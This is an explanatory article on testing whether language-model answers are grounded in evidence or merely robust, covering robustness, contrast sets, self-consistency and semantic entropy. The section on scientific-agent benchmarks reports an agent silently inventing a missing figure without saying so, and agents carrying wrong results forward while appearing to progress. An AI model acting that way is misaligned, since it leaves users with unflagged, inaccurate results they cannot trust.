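# Whether AI systems can verify that their outputs rest on evidence and are not merely robust

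## What does it mean for an answer to be robust, and to be grounded in evidence?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. People often supply material along with a question, such as a contract, a web page or a medical image, and this material is the model's context. A model can also answer without context, using what its numerical weights retain from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. An answer usually looks the same whether it came from the context or from parametric knowledge.

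An AI system's answer is robust if it stays the same when someone rewords the question or asks it again, and grounded if it rests on evidence. Testing robustness takes little more than time and computing power. Grounding is harder to check, since a model may repeat an unfounded answer as steadily as a well-founded one. Researchers have begun to study whether AI systems can check the grounding of one another's answers or their own.

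A small example shows that robustness and grounding in evidence are separate questions. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) started from 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors, with seven one-sentence documents for each. The researchers gave four models a document and a question, and told them to follow the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Asked for the capital of France, a model that follows these instructions will answer "Paris" whether the document reads "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills." If the document reads "The capital of France is Tokyo," it will answer "Tokyo". The wording of these documents is illustrative, but the models did behave this way. In nearly every condition, 92 to 100 percent of runs fitted the expected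 pattern, and the researchers analysed only those runs.

### Robust in what respect?

In ordinary speech a coffee machine is simply robust. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that in machine learning the word needs more places filled in. There is a target, the thing that is supposed to stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that someone changes. There is also a domain, meaning the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, meaning how much movement in the target is acceptable. The target T is robust to the modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

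d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

where d measures how far the target has moved and α is the tolerance. The expression "do" comes from the statistics of causation and stands for an intervention: someone reaches in and sets M to the value m, instead of waiting for m to turn up by itself.

Suppose the target is the answer about France, the modifier is the wording of the question, the domain is ten paraphrases, and the tolerance is zero. If all ten paraphrases yield "Paris", the answer is robust to rewording in that domain. A single "Lyon" would make that claim false, because the definition gives every case in the domain equal weight, however unlikely it is. Now suppose the target is the same but the modifier is the document. If the domain contains only the sentence about snow and another neutral one from the experiment, "The library was open until late," the answer is again robust. It is no longer robust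 if the domain also includes the Tokyo sentence. The model is the same throughout, so we can't say whether it is robust until we specify the target and the modifier.

The choice of target matters just as much. Freiesleben and Grote discuss a model's overall performance, its individual predictions and the explanations that accompany them, and one of these can be robust when another is not. Under each rewording, a model might get one capital wrong that it previously got right and another right that it previously got wrong, so its accuracy stays the same while its answers change. Stability can even be a bad sign. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, so they ought to change when the model does, but Freiesleben and Grote point to the finding that such maps are robust to the specifics of the model.

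They also describe a limiting case in which no intervention on the modifier ever changes the target. The modifier is then not a cause of the target, and the target is trivially robust to it. For example, a model that answers "Paris" whatever document it receives would pass any test of robustness to documents because it ignores them. Finding out whether a model uses its documents therefore requires a test of sensitivity, the tendency of an output to change when something that ought to change it is altered. In practice, testing either property involves perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a model's input, internal state or sampling, made to see whether the output changes. The output should stay the same in a test of robustness and change in a test of sensitivity.

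Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* reports an argument by Vandenburgh that a model yields knowledge only if it is robust to error because it registers the right features, and would also predict accurately in counterfactual scenarios. Without the condition about features, a lucky guess that a model repeats under every paraphrase of a question would qualify as knowledge.

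### Two routes to one answer

Both the document and the model's memory can lead to the answer, and a small causal diagram helps keep track of these two routes. An arrow from one item to another means that intervening on the first can change the second.

```
what the document says  --->  answer  <---  parametric knowledge
                                ^
                                |
     wording of the question, length and position of the text
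```

The two upper arrows compete when the document contradicts the model's memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that London is Poland's capital, and then asked for Poland's capital, without saying which source to prefer. Over 47,299 such prompts covering 218 countries, the models gave the memorized capital about 30 percent of the time on average, and larger models tended to rely more on memory. The researchers also tested what the models could answer without the false statement. Some of the smaller ones could not name the author of a single book in the set. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, this is little evidence that it favors documents over memory, because it had no memorized answer to give instead.

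The diagram also gives a meaning to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the document had named Lima, the model would have answered "Lima". A tester can often check such a claim about a language model by changing the document and running the program again, whereas counterfactuals about most historical events remain speculative.

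### Support and dependence

An answer is grounded in evidence when the evidence supports it and the model produced it because of the content of the evidence. Support is a relation between texts or facts, and it holds when the evidence, if true, gives good reason to accept the answer. Dependence is a causal relation, and it holds when the model would have answered differently if the evidence had been absent or different.

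Many evaluations measure only whether sources support an answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, under which human annotators judge whether underlying sources support a model's output. An annotator can do this by comparing the answer with the source, without knowing how the model produced the answer.

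In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the information supports the answer. They take information that points to a particular answer, remove it, and ask the question again four times, because a model's output can vary from one sample to the next. The information counts as influential if the model gave that answer when the information was present but in at most one of the four reruns. It counts as non-influential if the model did not give that answer when the information was present, or gave it in three or four of the reruns. If the model gave the answer with the information present and in exactly two reruns, the case is not scored. The scoring does not consider whether the answer is correct.

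These tests give the following results for the three answers about France.

| Document | Answer | Is it true? | Does the document support it? | Does it depend on the document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Yes | Yes | Not on the document's presence, but on the city it names |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Yes | No | No |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | No | Yes | Yes |

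In the bottom row, the answer "Tokyo" is false but grounded in evidence, because the document states it outright and the model would have answered "Paris" without the document. A grounded answer can repeat errors in its source, so checking that an answer is grounded can't establish that it is true.

The snow case shows the reverse, a true answer with no grounding in the document. The answer "Paris" may rest on texts about France in the training data, but neither the model nor its user can point to those texts in the exchange, or alter them to see whether the answer changes. The case shows only that the sentence about snow contributed nothing to the answer.

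The top row is hard to classify. If the document is removed, the model still answers "Paris", so Zhou and colleagues would class the document as non-influential. But if "Paris" is changed to "Tokyo" in the document, the answer changes too. The two conditions in the definition, "absent or different", therefore give opposite results. The document and the model's training would each have produced "Paris" alone, which philosophers call overdetermination, and the answer doesn't show which of them produced it. Zhou and colleagues say that their measure concerns dependence and not the model's internal reliance on the information.

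Both conditions, support and dependence, are needed because an answer can meet one without the other. Support without dependence can be a coincidence. A model that answers from memory will agree with a correct document as long as its memory is correct, but it will keep giving the old answer after the facts and the document change. In dependence without support, the material changes the output without giving a reason for it. In the experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, one of the smaller models failed to fit the expected pattern in nearly a fifth of the runs with an irrelevant fact, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa," mainly because it refused to answer. A sentence about Canada seems to have changed the reply to a question about another country. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also require both support and causal impact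 for a citation to be faithful.

Philosophers have long drawn this distinction for human belief. *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* (Silva and Oliveira) separates having justification to believe something from justifiedly believing it. The basing relation connects a belief to the reason for which someone holds it. According to one account described in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017), a belief rests on a reason if the person would be disposed to revise or abandon the belief if they lost that reason. Asking a model the same question again without the document is a similar test.

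Some philosophers reject the causal requirement. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case by Keith Lehrer in which a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it and sees that the argument is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome his wish to believe the client guilty. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, even though it does not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, and held that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if his faith in the cards is the only cause of his belief. The disagreement matters less for users of AI systems who have read the document and seen that it supports the answer, because they have a reason to accept the answer however the model produced it.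 Whether an answer depends on the evidence matters when nobody will check it against the source.

### Depending on what the evidence says

Dependence alone is still not enough, because something can cause a belief without being grounds for it. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. He would not have the belief if he had not seen her, but seeing her is not part of his grounds for it.

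Fouilhé and colleagues gave language models a false statement about a capital, followed by a question, and inserted a passage about plant cells between the two. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, about 128 tokens (word pieces) of the passage raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29 to 93 percent. In other model families the effect was inconsistent, and the share often fell, by up to 38.8 percentage points. The phrasing of the question mattered even more. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that opens "Of course, the capital of..." changed the reliance on memory by up to 95 points. An answer can therefore depend on text unrelated to capitals, and a test that only shows that the context made a difference would count this as use of evidence.

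A stronger, explanatory requirement is therefore that the answer must depend on the content of the evidence, not just on its presence, length or position. Eftekharizadeh (2026) uses a similar distinction in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how models explain themselves. Eftekharizadeh tests the claim that a cue's identity influences the explanation beyond the effect of the tokens the cue occupies, and insists on a control that removes the identity while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The France documents already come close to this control. All seven have the same number of tokens, so replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" changes the sentence's content but not its length or position.

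The problem is easier to see with images, where a model may react to blurring without having used the part of the photograph that settles the question. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a training method based on a causal diagram in which relevant evidence, irrelevant parts of the scene and prior knowledge can all lead to the same answer. The method neutralizes the region likely to hold the evidence and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. It then does the same to regions of equal area elsewhere in the image, and credits the answer only if the fall is larger for the evidence region. The comparison depends on choosing the right region, and because the regions come from ordinary object labels, the chosen one may miss the evidence needed for a particular question.

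### Who could do the checking?

Checking truth, support and dependence requires different kinds of access, so it matters who the verifier is. A person can open an atlas and find that the document about Tokyo is false. They could not learn this from the document or the model's reply alone, although a conflicting memory might raise a suspicion. The same person cannot tell which of the two replies that say "Paris" depended on a document, because their text is identical.

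A second model or program can compare an answer with a source, and it can also rerun the first model with a different document. A simple program that searches for the string "Tokyo" has no stored knowledge about France to affect its result, but a second language model does have parametric knowledge, which can influence its verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a model that judged answers from HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting false answers, without seeing the source. The model flagged 54 percent of correct answers as wrong when given the question and the answer, and 20 percent when given only the answer. The question contained no evidence, but it appears to have led the judge to recall what it took to be the right answer and compare the given answer with that. A verifier of this sort might reject "Tokyo" as unsupported even when the document supports it and the error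 is in the document.

The remaining candidate is the model that gave the answer. It can compare the document with its own memory, so it is reasonably well placed to judge whether the document supports the answer. Judging whether the answer depends on the document is harder, because that concerns what the model would have answered in a run with a different document, which has not happened. The model would need a way to start that run, or a usable trace in its own processing of how it reached the present answer.

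## How is robustness tested by changing the input?

Robustness tests change something in a model's input that should not matter, such as the phrasing, a few typing errors or an irrelevant detail. Sensitivity tests instead change something that should matter, such as a number or a premise.

A simple arithmetic problem shows why a model has to pass both tests. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of finding how many trees Mark has in his backyard if he starts with 12 and plants 13 more. Two crude programs could be given this problem with a few changes. One always prints 25, and the other adds up every number in the text.

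| Change to the problem | Correct answer | Program that always prints 25 | Program that adds every number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| "Mark owns 12 trees and puts in another 13" | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Add "His fence is 6 feet high" | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| Replace 12 and 13 with 10 and 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Replace 13 with 20 | 32 | 25 | 32 |
| Mark decides not to plant the 13 trees | 12 | 25 | 25 |

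Rewording the problem or adding noise never changes the answer of the program that prints 25. It would get a perfect score on a test that only made changes that should not matter, although it never uses the problem's text. It fails in the last two rows, where the correct answer changes. The adding program uses the numbers in the problem, so it gets the version with 20 trees right, but it also adds in the fence and the trees that Mark never planted.

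The tester also has to check that the new answer is correct, because a program that printed a random number would change its answer after nearly every edit.

### Separating the numbers from the wording

When a model's answer changes after an edit, the tester still has to work out which part of the problem caused the change. Stolfo and colleagues divide a word problem into its numbers N, its arithmetic operations O and the rest of its wording S. The numbers and operations determine the correct result G, and the model gives an answer R.

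```
operations (O) ---> correct result (G) ---> model's answer (R)
                          ^                      ^     ^
                          |                      |     |
                     numbers (N) ----------------+     |

|
                     wording (S) ----------------------+
```

In a sound solver, the numbers affect the answer only through the correct result. The arrows that go directly from the numbers and the wording to the answer represent unwanted influences, such as a bias toward numbers that were common in the training data.

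To measure these influences, the researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers before an edit, P, with the probabilities after it, P′. If δ is the distance between the two and E is the average over many edits, the total and direct effects of the numbers are

TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new numbers drawn from the whole permitted range

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new numbers drawn only from those that give the same result G

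Changing 12 + 13 to 10 + 15 counts toward the direct effect. The sum is still 25, so any change in the model's answer is a fault. The total effect also includes edits such as 12 + 20, which should change the answer. A good model therefore has a high total effect (it is sensitive) and a low direct effect (it is robust). The simplest choice for δ is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. On that measure, the program that always prints 25 has a direct effect of zero, which is ideal, but also a total effect of zero, which is the worst possible value.

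The researchers tested the wording in the same way. Replacing the text with another that has the same operations gives the direct effect of the wording, and replacing it with one that has different operations gives the total effect of the text. They couldn't measure the effect of the operations directly, because they had no way to change an operation without also changing some of the irrelevant wording. They could only compare the two effects and infer roughly how much the operations contributed.

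The study's results are dated, since it tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the first LLaMA. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) changed their answers almost as often when an edit preserved the correct result as when it changed the result. GPT-3 Davinci-003 did far better on problems with two numbers, where only 17 percent of the edits that preserved the result changed its answer. On problems with three numbers, 87 percent of such edits did.

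One smaller result bears more directly on grounding. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained further to follow instructions. It changed its answers less often than LLaMA did when an edit left the correct answer the same, but also when an edit changed the correct answer. A test of robustness alone would have counted this as an improvement.

### Contrast sets

The new answer to the tree problem can be calculated, but in most language tasks a person has to judge what the new answer should be. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who build a test dataset make small changes to its items by hand and judge the new answers themselves. Most of the changes alter the correct answer, and the edited items form a contrast set. One original item pairs photographs with the true statement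 that two chow dogs of similar color and pose are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false.

In symbols, a contrast set C(x) holds inputs x′ that lie close to an original input x, each with its correct answer y′. A model is consistent on the set if its answer ŷ is right every time:

ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Researchers edit test items because ordinary test sets have gaps that a model can exploit. SNLI, for example, is a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can score well partly by spotting such words. Small edits change the correct answer but leave most of these cues in place, so a model that relies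 on the cues gets the edited items wrong. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models performed up to 25 percent worse on them than on the original tests. Producing some 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work.

A contrast set can expose failures but not rule them out, because nobody can write and label every input close to the original. A program could pass all six rows of the table about Mark's trees and still add when a problem calls for division. The researchers point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

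Edited pairs can also be added to a model's training data, where they are called counterfactually augmented data. Stolfo and colleagues cite Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who had people make minimal changes to texts for sentiment classification, the task of telling favorable texts from unfavorable ones. Training on such pairs should make it harder for a model to rely on words that just happen to accompany the right answer. But it also weakens later tests that use the same sort of edit, because the model may have learned the editors' habits. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of the training data for a similar reason.

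### Counterfactual invariance

For changes that should not matter, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a formal condition. Let X be the input and Z some property that should not influence the prediction. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. The researchers call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if changes in Z alone never alter its output, which in symbols is

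f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′

Exceptions with zero probability do not count. For example, X might be a restaurant review, Z the cuisine, and f a program that rates how favorable the review is. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the rating. This requirement is a strict form of robustness, with zero tolerance and a domain that contains every value of Z.

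A constant function meets the condition for any Z, so the program that always prints 25 is counterfactually invariant to everything. Invariance is useful only when combined with accuracy. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate invariant predictor when they ask which one will work well on new kinds of data.

Checking the condition is harder than stating it. A dataset of shoe reviews contains what each customer wrote, but not what the same customer would have written had they disliked the shoes. Veitch and colleagues conclude that nobody can check counterfactual invariance from such data, and they derive weaker conditions that ordinary data can test. Suppose a program predicts the star rating Y of a film from the text of a review, the rating influences the text, and the genre Z should not matter. An invariant program must then satisfy

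f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which means that among reviews with the same star rating, the predictions are statistically independent of genre. A program can satisfy this and still change its prediction for a particular review when somebody edits the genre, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. It also depends on the direction of cause and effect. When the text influences the thing to predict, as a review influences how many readers vote it helpful, a different condition can apply.

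A tester can get around part of the problem by editing the text and running the language model again. But the edited text is not always the one the formula requires. A delighted customer may write a longer and more detailed review than a disappointed one, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" leaves the length unchanged. Someone also has to decide what belongs in Z. Veitch and colleagues note that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict opinions of it depends on the application. Similarly, to test grounding, the tester has to decide what counts as evidence before changing any of it.

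### Answers that stay when they should change

Research on image classifiers has mostly worried about oversensitivity. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an image with small changes that mean nothing to a person but cause the classifier to change its label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the reverse. If D is the classifier's label and o is the label a competent human would give, the two faults for an image x and an altered version x* are

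too sensitive: o(x*) = o(x) but D(x*) ≠ D(x)

too invariant: o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x)

To find cases of excessive invariance, the researchers built a network that can run backwards, from its final internal values to an image. Some of these values determine the class probabilities, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the values that determine the class probabilities for one image with the remaining values from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A similar attack worked on a conventional network.

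A network can be highly accurate and still miss changes that should alter its prediction. In a simpler experiment, a network learned to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It reached 100 percent accuracy, but the researchers could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They partly blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for the right label even if it uses only a few of the cues that bear on that label.

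Training against oversensitivity may make models more likely to miss changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable than classifiers without that training to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction. Alpaca's results on word problems are consistent with this, though the systems are otherwise very different.

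Text models can be just as unresponsive. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started with a question that a model answered and took words out of it. They defined the importance of the word xᵢ in an input x as the drop in the model's confidence in its answer y when that word is missing:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

In the basic procedure, the researchers removed the least important word from the input, recalculated the importance of the remaining words, and repeated this while the model's answer stayed the same. One question asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, and the accompanying passage gave the answer, his Colorado Springs experiments. When the researchers cut the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

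Reading-comprehension questions shortened in this way averaged 2.3 words. People's scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions, while the model gave the same answers as before. The passage was unchanged and still supported the answer, but the model's confidence did not reflect that most of the question was missing.

Another passage says where each of two football teams practiced before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced. The procedure removed "Broncos" first. The question then no longer identified a team, but the model still named the Broncos' practice ground with about 90 percent confidence. This doesn't prove that the model ignores team names, because the procedure looks for words the model can do without. A tester could check by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", the other team, and seeing whether the answer changes to the Panthers'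 practice ground. Feng and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training the models to be uncertain about shortened questions. After this training, the shortened questions averaged five words, and accuracy on full questions did not fall.

Inputs that look meaningless to people can still contain information. Carter, Jain and colleagues (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, made confident predictions with 95 percent of an image masked, even though people could make out nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. For ImageNet, pixels from the border of the picture were enough to train and test a classifier. The border evidently contains information about what is in the picture, perhaps because certain objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds. So these classifiers depend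 on the image, but not necessarily on the part a person would accept as evidence.

When a model takes both a picture and a question, a tester can leave out the picture. In one visual example from Feng and colleagues, a model answered "yellow" when asked the color of a flower, and gave the same answer when the question was just "flower?". If such a model also said "yellow" without any picture, that answer could only come from the question and what the model learned in training. This would not show that the model ignores pictures when it has them, though, and testing it with a photograph of a red flower would be more informative.

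### When the data in a scientific task are wrong

Language models now also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and may use tools. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 620 problems from biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They split each problem into 3 to 13 turns, with later turns building on earlier ones, and ran every agent on both a clean version and one with one of 13 types of perturbation. The last column gives the average fall in task accuracy, in percentage points.

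| Stage | What changes | Fall in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Scientific terms | 5.2 |
| | Units and dimensions | 5.5 |
| | Variables and symbols | 5.6 |
| | A necessary condition goes missing | 21.5 |
| Processing evidence | A false premise | 25.6 |
| | A wrong citation or attribution | 11.2 |
| | Altered data or statistics | 44.5 |
| | Conflict between sources | 5.7 |
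| Reasoning | A contradiction between steps | 51.4 |
| | Correlation presented as causation | 66.7 |
| | A misleading method | 34.0 |
| Drawing a conclusion | Pressure to leave out uncertainty | 9.7 |
| | Pressure from authority | 53.4 |

Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which the final answer matches the original reference solution and the agent reached it by a scientifically valid process. Three other measures cover the turns from the perturbation to the end. Information correctness is the share of these turns in which the agent uses correct facts, values and intermediate results. Task progression is the share in which the agent completes the current step and produces what later steps need. Reasoning validity is the share in which the intermediate result is correct and the reasoning behind it is sound. Claude Opus 5 and human annotators judged the results without knowing which model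 had produced them, and a criterion counted as met only if both agreed that it was. Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, though the human check limits the harm this could do.

When the researchers altered data or statistics, average task accuracy dropped from 93.9 to 49.5 percent, with losses of 34.4 to 52.7 points for individual models. Task progression fell by only about two points. The agents kept completing steps and passing on results, so a user who watched only the workflow would have seen very few signs of trouble.

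Higher accuracy on the clean tasks did not ensure a smaller loss when the researchers introduced a false premise. GPT-5.6 fell 31.1 points, from 96.4 percent to about 65, while GPT-5.5 fell 21.3 points, from 94.8 percent to about 74. Claude Opus 5 fell 16.9 points, from 89.1 percent to about 72. GPT-5.6's higher starting accuracy does not fully explain its larger loss, because it also finished below the other two models.

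These losses cannot be read as failures of grounding, because the correct answer is always the one to the original problem, even after the data have changed. In a genetics example, the agent has to compare how common a type of mutation is in two groups, and the correct difference is 22.8 percentage points. The researchers then changed the label of one mutation in the table. The agent worked from the new table and got 6.1 points, which is right for that table but is scored as an error. Unless something else in the task revealed that the label was false, the answer was grounded in the evidence the agent had. An agent that ignored the table and gave the published result from memory would have been scored as correct.

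The example for wrong citations is a clearer case of poor grounding. The agent reported an effect of 6.12, which a summary attributed to a cited study, even though it also had the original results, in which the largest effect was 4.80. Yet wrong citations lowered task accuracy by only 11.2 points on average, a quarter of the loss from altered data, so the size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how badly an agent handled its evidence.

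In another example, the agent had to date a piece of fossil wood by comparing its radioactivity with that of living wood. The researchers removed the figure for living wood, which was 15.3 decays per minute. The agent used 15.0, a number that appeared nowhere in the task, without pointing out that the figure was missing. Its estimate of the wood's age fell only from 15,400 years to 15,200.

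## Does giving the same answer every time show that a model has evidence for it?

A model can give different answers to the same question. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it takes less probable ones more often. Asking the same question ten times at an ordinary temperature produces ten samples, and several widely used methods treat agreement among the samples as a sign that the answer is true.

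These methods are easy to apply because they need neither a source nor a reference answer. But they vary only the random draw, so agreement among the samples shows that an answer is robust to chance without showing that it depends on evidence.

### How agreement becomes a score

The simplest method is a vote, as in self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced for reasoning problems. A model works through the same problem several times, and the method selects the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT, by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues, checks longer texts by sampling further passages from the same prompt and comparing each sentence of the original with them. If the original gives a politician's birthplace as Leeds and the other passages name four different towns, SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence about Leeds a bad score.

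Counting votes is awkward when the same answer can take many forms. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which first sorts the samples into clusters with the same meaning, so that "polar bear" and "It's the polar bear" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the samples spread over the clusters. In its simplest form,

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the samples in cluster c and the sum runs over all clusters. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Versions with access to the model's probabilities can use those to weight the clusters instead of counting samples.

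Suppose a model answers the question "What is the national animal of Greenland?" ten times. Six samples name the polar bear, which is correct, three the Arctic fox and one the musk ox. The entropy is then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90

If all ten samples fall into one cluster, p(c) is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the entropy.

| Ten samples | Winner of the vote | Semantic entropy (nats) |
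|---|---|---|
| Ten different animals | None | 2.30 |
| 6 polar bear, 3 Arctic fox, 1 musk ox | Polar bear | 0.90 |
| 10 polar bear | Polar bear | 0 |
| 10 Arctic fox | Arctic fox | 0 |

The bottom two rows both get the score for perfect agreement, although one answer is right and the other is wrong. The formula uses only the cluster sizes, so swapping the animals' names wouldn't change the result.

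The score also doesn't show whether an answer is grounded. In the example about France, ten answers of "Tokyo" that follow the document have an entropy of 0, and so do ten answers of "Paris" after the sentence about snow, but only "Tokyo" is grounded in its document.

Agreement between answers also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that has nothing to do with evidence. At temperature 0, a model asked any question ten times will normally give the same answer each time, even if its training data contained no information about the subject.

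### What these methods were built to catch

Agreement is still worth checking, because scattered answers are a sign of guesswork. Suppose the training data contained nothing about the birth year of an obscure painter. A model asked for the year may still produce one, but nothing in the data favors 1871 over 1874, so repeated samples will tend to differ. If the correct year had appeared often in the training data, most samples would probably contain it.

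The developers of semantic entropy designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which are wrong answers that vary from one sample or wording to another. They did not claim that it would catch a falsehood that a model learned in training and so repeats.

Researchers often judge a detector of errors by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached 0.78 on base models, which have learned only to continue text. It would rank about 78 of 100 pairs of wrong and right answers correctly, which is useful for a method that consults no outside source.

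Disagreement among a model's samples suggests that it is guessing, but agreement doesn't show that it has evidence. The samples can share an error, especially as they all come from the same weights and so are not independent pieces of evidence. Taking a majority vote can even make a wrong answer more likely, because adding samples brings the vote closer to the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, a single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over 11 samples about 75 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98 percent of the time.

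How much this matters depends on how many errors are persistent, meaning that a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples and wordings.

### Errors that no rewording cures

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated errors that a change of wording can fix from errors that it can't. Gal also helped develop semantic entropy. The researchers put factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without supplying any documents. They then tested many variants of each question, combining paraphrases that added no hints with different instructions and sampling settings. They gave each wrong answer to the original question one of three labels.

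| Name in the study | What happens across the variants | Share of wrong answers if every instruction asks for an answer | Share if one instruction permits "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Semantic illusion" | At least one variant produces the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| "Confabulation" | No variant produces the right answer or an expression of uncertainty | 36% | 4% |
| "Expressed uncertainty" | No variant produces the right answer, but at least one produces an expression of uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

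The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People tend to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Nearly two-thirds of the errors were curable in this sense, but the researchers could recognize the cure because they had the correct answers. Across 30 paraphrases of a typical curable question, only about 17 percent of Gemma's answers and 13 percent of Llama's were right. Someone who reworded a question and compared the answers without an answer key would see a few correct replies among many wrong ones. If the wrong ones mostly agreed, choosing the most common answer would produce an error.

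The 36 percent in the middle row is an upper bound, because another paraphrase might produce the right answer. But labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, so more ordinary rewording seems unlikely to correct many more answers.

An error in that row may also not be persistent in the strict sense, because the label requires only that every variant fail. The model could name a different wrong year each time, and checking whether its answers agree could catch that. This may be why seven uncertainty-based detectors did about equally well on both kinds of error when every instruction asked for an answer. They missed 34 percent of the errors that no variant corrected and 36 percent of those that at least one did. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods in all, including SelfCheckGPT.

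Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, though. The same seven methods led to a correct answer for about 30 percent of the curable errors they detected, but only 4 percent of those that persisted in every variant. Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of these persistent errors, about 20 percent.

With one instruction that permitted "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed wrong and showed no doubt under any variant fell from 36 to 4 percent (last column of the table). In most of these cases the model could express doubt, but the other instructions had not allowed it. The detectors missed half of the remaining errors on average, with large differences between methods.

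### Errors that survive resampling

Huang and colleagues studied a narrower class, wrong answers that a model produces with very high probability. They put 22,267 questions to five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The researchers first ran the models at temperature 0 and calculated the average probability of the tokens in each answer:

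p̄ = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

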